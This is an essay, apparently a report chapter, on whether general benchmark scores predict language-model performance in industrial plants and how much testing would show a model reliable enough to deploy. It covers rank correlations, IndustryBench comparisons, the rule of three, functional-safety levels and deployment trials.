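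A plant can test models privately on its own records. Private questions are unlikely to be in any model's training data, and they fit the plant's machines better than a public benchmark could. But outsiders cannot check the results, and every plant has to repeat the work. An industry association could hold confidential cases from several companies, run the models on them and publish only the number and type of errors. Companies would still have to trust the association with their data, but model makers would no longer be testing their own models.

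## Do general scores predict industrial performance?

Tests built for a single sector are costly, and a plant manager could use a public leaderboard instead if the model that does best on general tests also does best on questions from a steelworks. Huang and colleagues made an early version of this argument when they called exam questions a good proxy for a model's potential. Researchers can now check it against far larger collections of scores.

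### How closely do scores on different tests agree?

A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation. Suppose two tests each put the same $n$ models in order, and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two positions. Then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *Benchmark correlations* a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two coding tests, and still 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. Scores on subjects within one exam suite correlate even more strongly. In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 MMLU questions and found a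 median correlation of 0.916 between scores on pairs of subjects.

When scores rise and fall together like this, a single number can replace many of them. The main factor is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the difference between models as possible. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that this factor explains 90% of the variance among 19 models on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. In human cognitive tests, the main factor typically explains 40–60%.

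The share is lower, about half, in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. That analysis uses the data behind the organisation's capability index, which combines 39 benchmarks, including tests of video understanding, computer use and games. This variety probably explains part of the difference. Work in a plant ranges from recalling a standard to reading a gauge, so the more varied collection is probably the better guide.

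### The case for one cheap test

If one factor explains most differences between models, a short test that measures it well should be enough to rank them. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, shows which questions such a test needs. In the version that Xie and colleagues use, a model with ability $\theta$ answers a question correctly with probability

$$P = \frac{e^{a\theta + d}}{1 + e^{a\theta + d}},$$

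where $d$ is how easy the question is and $a$ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The question's information about the model's ability is $a^2P(1-P)$. It is greatest when the model has an even chance of answering correctly, and close to zero when every model gets the question right or every model gets it wrong.

*DualEval* (2026) uses this kind of measure to choose questions from existing benchmarks. In all three of its domains, the most informative 10% of questions reproduced the full ranking with a correlation of at least 0.95, and the top 30% with at least 0.99. If the same were true of C-Eval's test set, about 1,200 of its 12,342 questions would rank the models almost as well as the full set. The selection needs updating as models improve, because a question that separates today's models may be too easy for the next ones.

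General scores can also predict results on a specialised task. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot LLM-Generated Parent Selection in Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2026) asked language models to write part of a program that evolves formulas to fit data. The models' ranking on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had a correlation of 0.94 with how well the formulas fitted the data used to develop them. For SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the correlation was 1.00. It fell to 0.6 on data the program had not used, the kind that matters in practice. The comparison is also small, because not every model had a published score on each benchmark.

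A plant could also combine general scores with a small test of its own. MMLU's smallest subject has only 91 questions, and Xie and colleagues estimate a model's ability in each subject more accurately by also using its answers in the others. A plant with 50 real fault cases might do the same, starting from the model's general scores and adjusting them based on its results on those cases. But the method works best when results on the new questions follow the same pattern as results on the old ones, and it is disputed whether this holds for industrial questions.

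### What the common factor might be

Scores on different tests agree partly because large models beat small ones, and new models beat old ones, on nearly everything. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in analyses of benchmark scores is often just a proxy for model size. The MMLU data fit this view, since the models range from 1 billion to 238 billion parameters, and about 98% of them are community variants of a fairly small set of closely related originals.

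A wide range of release dates has a similar effect. Epoch AI points out that one of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. A plant manager, however, chooses among a few recent models of similar strength.

Agreement between benchmarks is harder to measure within a narrower period. Krakauer found that the main factor explained 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released since September 2024. The later group has only four models, though, and even unrelated scores could produce a figure of that size with so few. The correlation of only 0.04 between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam suite, is a better hint of specialisation.

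Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, tested 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors instead of one. The number depends partly on their rule that the factors account for 85% of the variance, so the result is compatible with one large main factor, but it does mean that models with similar overall ratings can have different strengths. One of the eight factors is precision, meaning exact agreement with reference figures and facts, which is close to what a plant operator needs when asking for a pressure limit. The team suggests choosing a model by its profile of skills.

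Epoch AI's second analysis found a smaller pattern beside the main factor. Anthropic's Claude models tended to do better than their overall level suggested at tasks that involve using software, and worse at vision and mathematics. Epoch AI uses this pattern to distinguish two explanations of the main factor. Models might have one underlying ability that improves everything at once, or many separate abilities that developers improve together because customers want all of them. The Claude pattern is mild evidence for separate abilities. If that explanation is right, industrial performance would lag wherever developers had not invested, rather than improve without anyone working on it.

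Epoch AI proposes checking whether general scores predict results on a test of something unusual that has not leaked into training data. In the neuropsychological study, models' scores on one puzzle, which required completing a visual pattern, had a correlation of just 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. The study covers only ten models, but this result is a reason not to assume that a model with a good exam score will be good at inspecting parts.

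### A check on industrial questions

Industrial benchmarks are also fairly unusual tests. The general ranking used here is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks into one score. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* gives the scores of five leading models and reports that Kimi K2.5 scored lower than all five. All six models are also on *IndustryBench*, so the two rankings can be compared.

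| Model | General index | Rank | *IndustryBench* final score | Rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 1 | 2.083 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53 | 2 | 2.011 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51 | 3.5 | 1.807 | 6 | −2.5 | 6.25 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51 | 3.5 | 1.976 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| GLM-5 | 50 | 5 | 1.811 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | below 50 | 6 | 1.929 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

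The squared differences add up to 10.5, so

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 10.5}{6 \times 35} = 0.70.$$

(Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 share a rank, which makes the formula slightly inexact, but the exact calculation also gives 0.70.)

This correlation is close to the 0.73 that Epoch AI found between ordinary benchmarks, but it is based on six models. Random rankings would agree at least this well about one time in fourteen. The agreement comes entirely from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which lead both lists; among the other four models, the correlation is about −0.1.

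The result also depends on how the models ran and how the benchmark scored them. The index probably tested models with reasoning switched on, while the *IndustryBench* scores in the table come from its default setting without thinking. Only four of the six models have scores in thinking mode. Their order matches the index except that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro swap places, which gives a correlation of 0.8. Using the scores from before the safety check instead of the final scores lowers the correlation for all six models to 0.41, mainly because Kimi K2.5 rises to second place.

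Almost none of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues tested are on the general list, but the study's results can still show whether a model's rank on one kind of industrial question predicts its rank on another. The calculations below use the published scores, with Qwen-Plus as the judge of the engineering answers.

| Rankings compared | All 18 models | Smaller group of strong models | Correlation in that group |
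|---|---|---|---|
| Electric power and metallurgy | 0.97 | the five ranked third to seventh overall | −0.10 |
| Memory and engineering questions | 0.91 | the seven best on memory questions | 0.21 |

The 18 models, from the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-6-sol, rank in nearly the same order in power and metallurgy. Their scores on the memory questions, which resemble C-Eval's, also predict their order on the engineering questions very well. Among strong models, the agreement mostly disappears. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, ranked third in power and seventh in metallurgy.

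General scores can still be useful for choosing a model. The five models ranked third to seventh differ by only 2.2 points in power and 2.7 in metallurgy, so the choice among them matters little. Even a much larger test might not distinguish between similar models. Wang and colleagues compared models on 32,794 questions with answer options and found no significant difference between GPT-5 and either Gemini 2.5 Pro or Qwen-Plus. A manager who chose the leader of the general index would have picked Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also ranked first among all 17 models on *IndustryBench*.

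### What a ranking leaves out

Two tests can rank models in the same order and still imply very different failure rates. Results in power and metallurgy had a correlation of 0.97, and GPT-6-sol came first in both. But it fell 12 points short of full marks in power (0.876) and 22 points short in metallurgy (0.783). A steelworks that relied on the power results would choose the right model but expect far too few errors from it.

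The gap is even bigger for safety, which barely tracks accuracy. On *IndustryBench*, the rank correlation between correct answers and a low rate of safety violations is only 0.25 across the 17 models. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B were the worst on both measures. Without them the correlation is −0.10, so among the other 15 models, accuracy does not help a manager identify the safer ones.

General scores were no better at predicting safety results. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both score 51 on the general index, but the safety judge flagged 10.0% of GPT-5.2's answers and 14.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

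Cheap tests make this problem worse because they save money by dropping easy questions. If models answer a question correctly with probability $P$, then $P(1-P)$ is 0.0196 for a question they get right 98% of the time and 0.25 for one they get right half the time. If both questions distinguish between models equally well, the easier one provides about a thirteenth as much information for ranking them. *DualEval* recommends retiring such questions, which is sensible for a leaderboard. But models may also be right 98% of the time about whether to switch off the power before opening a machine, and the plant's operators need to know about the other 2%.

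### Do models tuned for an industry do better?

A general score would be a poor guide for choosing a model if extra training on industrial text regularly lifted weaker models above stronger general ones. Evidence so far suggests that tuning helps small models catch up with larger ones.

The clearest case is IndustryLLM, which Alibaba's team developed with the help of *IndustryBench*. It scored 2.030 on that benchmark, against 1.637 for the general-purpose model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in thinking mode. But the Qwen score comes from the February tests, and IndustryLLM appeared in September 2026. Without thinking, Qwen scored 1.751, which reduces the gain from 0.393 to 0.279.

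Among the leading general models tested in February, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in thinking mode, at 2.027. A fairly small tuned model therefore matched the best general model from about seven months earlier. This is useful for a plant that wants to run a model on its own computers, but it doesn't show that the tuned model would beat a general model of the same date.

General models also improve quickly without tuning. *IndustryBench* gave Qwen3-32B a final score of 1.394 and the newer, slightly smaller Qwen3.5-27B 1.870. This 0.476 gain is larger than the gain from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to IndustryLLM. The benchmark can't show whether the newer model's improvement came from its training data, its design or something else. A company that spends half a year tuning an old model may find that the next general release outperforms it, and would then have to tune that release too to stay ahead.

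Earlier results follow the same pattern. ChemELLM only matched DeepSeek-R1 on professional questions, GAIA performed slightly worse than GPT-4, and the small model that Jian and colleagues trained on data about screws matched a much larger one.

The teams that trained the tuned models ran all these comparisons themselves. *IndustryBench* initially ranked 17 models and IndustrialKnowEval 18, all of them general-purpose. A fairer test would run IndustryLLM and current general models on IndustrialKnowEval. That benchmark came out two months after IndustryLLM, so Alibaba's team is unlikely to have used its questions during development.

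### Three uses of a score

People use scores to choose a model, track progress and approve a model for deployment, but general scores are not equally useful for all three.

A general score is a good way to make a shortlist because it reliably separates strong models from weak ones and is free to the plant. The order within the shortlist means little, so the final choice should depend on what the score leaves out, such as the rate of safety violations, the price, or whether the model can run on the plant's own computers. Testing the shortlisted models on a few hundred of the plant's own questions would help more with that choice than a more precise leaderboard score.

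Single benchmarks saturate, so Epoch AI built a combined capability index that lets people compare models over periods longer than the useful life of one test. For each benchmark, Epoch AI also fits a curve that predicts a model's score from its index value. Someone could fit such a curve to an industrial benchmark. If new models repeatedly scored below it, their industrial knowledge would be falling behind their general ability. A team would have to run the industrial benchmark on every important new model, with the same judge and settings each time.

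A general score can only rule out deploying a model. Approval depends on the model's failure rate on the plant's own questions, with the documents and settings that staff will use. A new model version or set of documents can change that rate even if the model's general score stays the same.

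## How much testing would show that a model is reliable?

Measuring a low failure rate takes far more questions than ranking models does. A model with a high average score can still make many errors. One that scores 92% on C-Eval's 12,342 test questions gets about 990 wrong, and the score doesn't show which ones or whether the model would miss them again.

Errors also accumulate when a job has several steps. Suppose an assistant needs 20 steps to order a spare part, such as reading the fault code, finding the part number and checking the stock, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If one failed step spoils the order and failures are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability

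$$0.99^{20} \approx 0.82,$$

so almost one order in five goes wrong. For 99% of orders to succeed, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 times. A real system may do better than this if later steps catch earlier mistakes.

### What a test without errors proves

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the questions that staff ask, and a tester gives it $n$ of these questions, chosen at random. The chance that it makes no mistake is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

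$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 1,000 questions, a plant needs to test it on about 3,000 questions and find no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the model makes one error, the plant needs about 4,700 questions, and with two errors about 6,300.

By the same formula, a model with a perfect score on the 50 aircraft fault cases in CAMB could still have a failure rate as high as 6%. With a perfect score on the 131 effective questions in DiagnosticIQ, the rate could still be as high as 2.3%.

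The formula holds only if the test questions come from the same pool as the questions asked at the plant, and exam questions don't. A perfect score on C-Eval would show that a model fails on fewer than about one in 4,000 questions of the C-Eval kind, but it would set no upper limit on the model's failure rate in a grinding workshop.

Even when a test uses the right questions, the limit on the failure rate applies only to the average. If 5% of a plant's questions concern explosive dust, a test of 3,000 questions with no failures includes about 150 dust questions, and the model's failure rate on dust questions in general could still be 2%. To show that this rate is below 1 in 1,000, the plant has to test 3,000 dust questions without a failure. If its staff ask 200 questions a day, about 10 concern dust, so collecting 3,000 would take about 300 days.

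### The scale that safety engineers use

The functional-safety standard IEC 61508 shows what failure rates engineers demand of equipment that protects people. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that carry out safety functions (IEC, 2010). The basic guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) explains that these functions keep risks at an accepted level. One example is a circuit that stops a machine when somebody reaches into it.

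The standard has four safety integrity levels. For functions that are rarely needed, each level sets a range for the probability that the function fails dangerously when it is needed. The last column applies the rule of three to the upper end of each range.

| Level | Dangerous failures when needed | Trials without failure to show the rate is inside or below the band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | about 30 |
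| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

Passing that many trials would not be enough for a device to qualify for its level, because the standard also sets requirements for how engineers design and build it. The standard covers safety functions, not language models, so a question-answering assistant has no level, and the comparison only gives a sense of scale.

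For functions that work continuously, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour. Its most lenient band allows at most one per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. An assistant that answers 200 questions a day and gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 would give one about every five days.

### Real errors among faulty questions

A test for rare failures also needs a nearly perfect answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks, most in English and many considered saturated. They gave the questions to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys and removed ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete questions. On SVAMP, a set of school arithmetic problems, about three-quarters of the models' apparent errors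 came from faulty questions.

The remaining errors were real mistakes by the models. None of the 24 models was flawless on all the cleaned benchmarks, and the best, OpenAI's o1, got 0.75% of the questions wrong on average. Some mistakes followed a pattern. When asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738 although there was no remainder. It made this mistake 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number. A plant that asked the model how many drums or pallets to order could run into the same error repeatedly.

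Stronger models also made fewer errors, which supports the view that reliability improves with general ability. All the models date from January 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have surely improved. But each cleaned benchmark has only 100 to 274 questions, so even a model that made no errors on one could fail on 1% to 3% of similar questions.

### Asking the same question again

A model's average can stay almost the same from one run to the next while its individual answers change. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) tested GPT-5 by having it write test cases for 43 software requirements in three separate runs. About 96% of the test cases were valid each time, but for ten of the requirements the number of valid ones varied. The paper concludes that randomness has little effect on overall effectiveness. That is true of the average, but someone who needs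 one of those ten requirements could get more valid test cases in one run than in another.

Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured this on MMLU-Redux, a manually checked version of part of MMLU. They asked each model every question ten times and called its answer consistent if it chose the same option at least nine times. Here are four of the results, with the temperature in brackets:

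| Model | Average accuracy | Questions with a consistent answer | Accuracy on those questions | Consistently wrong, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (0.7) | 52.0% | 25% | 93% | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct (0.3) | 64.5% | 79% | 73% | 22% |
| Llama-3.3-70B (0.3) | 80.5% | 98% | 81% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-72B (1.0) | 82.3% | 87% | 88% | 10% |

Llama-3-8B's ten accuracy scores had a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, yet it answered just a quarter of the questions consistently. The larger models were much more consistent at low temperature, but Llama-3.3-70B was consistently wrong on 18% of the questions. Repeating a question can therefore reveal guessing, but not errors that a model makes every time.

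The team suggests that a model should decline to answer whenever its replies to a question disagree. With Qwen2.5-72B at a temperature of 1.0, this would leave 13% of the questions unanswered and raise accuracy on the rest from 82% to 88%. It would require up to ten replies per question, and the model would still give a consistent wrong answer to a tenth of all questions.

### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

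In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the broadest study of reliability so far, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made some tools fail, changed data formats and asked the agents how confident they were. Their twelve measures cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

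If an agent succeeds on a share $\hat p$ of its attempts at a task, the consistency of its outcomes is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

An agent that succeeds in all five attempts gets a consistency score of 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, because the agent's behaviour is predictable, though useless. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent, at 16.7%, was more consistent than ten others. Consistency scores should therefore be reported with accuracy scores.

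The team concludes that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rapid progress in capability. On the tracker, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. Because these scales differ, the size of the lag in reliability depends partly on how the team built its score. More accurate agents were mostly more reliable, with a rank correlation of 0.88 calculated from the tracker's figures. Accuracy is therefore a fair guide to which agents are more reliable, but not to how reliable each one is.

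Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model will be reliable. They agree that a model that is always right would be, but current models are far from that. Two models with 80% accuracy can behave very differently. One may always fail on the same fifth of the tasks, which a plant could identify and give to people. The other may fail on a different fifth each time, so the plant would never know which answers to check.

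### What a deployment test could look like

A plant could start with questions its staff have already asked in maintenance requests, shift logs and messages to supervisors. Questions logged during a small pilot would be better, because people may ask a chatbot things they would not ask a colleague.

The plant also has to record the machine's state at the time of each request. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, had four small open models decide whether to allow commands such as "Set machine speed to 100 RPM". A command should be allowed only if the light curtain, a sensor beam that detects people, is clear. The test had 15 pairs of cases with identical commands and opposite correct answers. Without the machine's readings, no model could reliably tell the two cases in a pair apart. With the readings, the four models got both cases right in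 13, 11, 4 and 0 of the pairs.

Plain accuracy can be misleading, as their wider set of 50 cases shows. Given only the command text, one model refused every command and scored 66%, while another allowed every command and scored 34%. The scores differed only because the set contained more unsafe commands than safe ones. A plant that included such pairs in its own test would quickly spot a model that always gives the same answer.

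Testers should then ask the model each question several times, both in the original wording and paraphrased, as Li and colleagues did with their industrial questions. Staff could write the paraphrases, since they know how their colleagues talk. Repeats measure consistency but do not count as new questions for the rule of three. A model that fails on a question one time in ten still has a 59% chance of getting it right five times in a row.

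If an expert needs five minutes per answer, grading 3,000 answers takes 250 hours. An LLM judge could first screen the answers for safety violations, so that the expert reviews only the ones it flags. The judge in IndustryBench caught all 24 violations that an expert confirmed, but with so few cases, it might still miss up to 12% by the rule of three. The plant could compensate by testing about 3,400 questions instead of 3,000. At the judge's false-alarm rate of 1.7%, the expert would then review about 58 safe answers as well as any real violations the judge flags. This works only if the judge is as accurate on the plant's questions, which the expert should check on a sample.

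Each error also needs a severity weight. Rabanser and colleagues use 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high severity. With these weights, one model's 40 minor errors add up to 10 points, while another's eight minor and two severe errors add up to 4. The second model looks better despite two dangerous answers, so the plant should set a separate limit on severe errors. Rabanser and colleagues likewise keep safety out of their overall average because a model that behaves well 99% of the time can still cause a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

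*ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) goes further by judging a model's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. An action gets no overall score if it fails any check on evidence, authority, procedure or predicted physical consequences. A model can correctly identify a cooling failure in a reactor and still fail because it relied on a suspect flow reading. The framework covers one reactor and one distillation column so far, and the team warns that passing it is not permission to deploy.

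*ADMITBench* also accepts "verify", "hold" and "escalate" as actions when the evidence is poor or the model lacks authority. A plant's test should do the same, and report how often the model declines as well as how often it is wrong, since a model that always declined would make no errors. The penalty for a wrong answer determines how sure the model should be before it replies. Chengdu Aircraft's three-point penalty set the threshold at 75%, and a 99-point penalty would set it at 99%.

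Such a rule works only if the model's confidence separates its good answers from its bad ones. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent agents' stated confidence matches their average accuracy better than earlier agents' did. But on the general assistant tasks, their confidence had not become noticeably better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

The last stage is a trial alongside human staff. At first, the model could answer real questions as they come in, while staff answer them as usual and no one acts on the model's replies. Experts would then compare the two sets of answers. At 200 questions a day, 3,000 questions would take 15 days, though a longer trial would include rarer events such as annual shutdowns. If the plant changes the model or its instructions after seeing the errors, it needs new questions for the next test, because it has fitted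 the system to the old ones.

### Do lookup tools and human checks lower the requirement?

A model in an industrial plant would probably have access to manuals, and a person would often check its answers. Both can reduce the number of errors that matter, so it would be unreasonable to hold the model alone to the failure rate required of the whole system.

Lookup tools change the failure rate but don't remove the need to measure it. The tests in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included questions about things that do not exist. Under the best conditions, the best model made up an answer 1.19% of the time and the median model about 25% of the time. Suppose 10 of a plant's 200 daily questions concern a machine or part that its documents don't cover. At these rates, the best model would invent an answer about once every eight days, and the median model two or three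 times a day.

Human review can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If the model gets one answer in 100 wrong and a reviewer catches nine out of ten errors, only one answer in 1,000 is wrong and gets past the reviewer. The plant could show this with 95% confidence by testing about 370 of the model's answers and giving the reviewer about 36 deliberately wrong ones, provided the model made no errors and the reviewer caught all the planted ones. This would take about 400 tests instead of 3,000.

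This calculation assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones. They may be harder, because a model's mistakes tend to sound plausible. Reviewers may also become less careful after weeks of correct answers. Often the only person who sees a reply is the operator who asked the question, and they asked because they did not know the answer. Rabanser and colleagues consider moderate reliability sufficient for tools whose output a person reviews, but that depends on the reviewer being able to recognise an error.

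Conventional safety equipment is a stronger check where the model controls a machine. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers the use of non-AI safety functions to protect equipment that an AI system controls. An interlock that stops the machine when the light curtain detects someone works whatever speed command the model sends. But it can't stop an operator from following bad advice by hand, such as a model's instruction to loosen the dust in the grinding workshop with compressed air.
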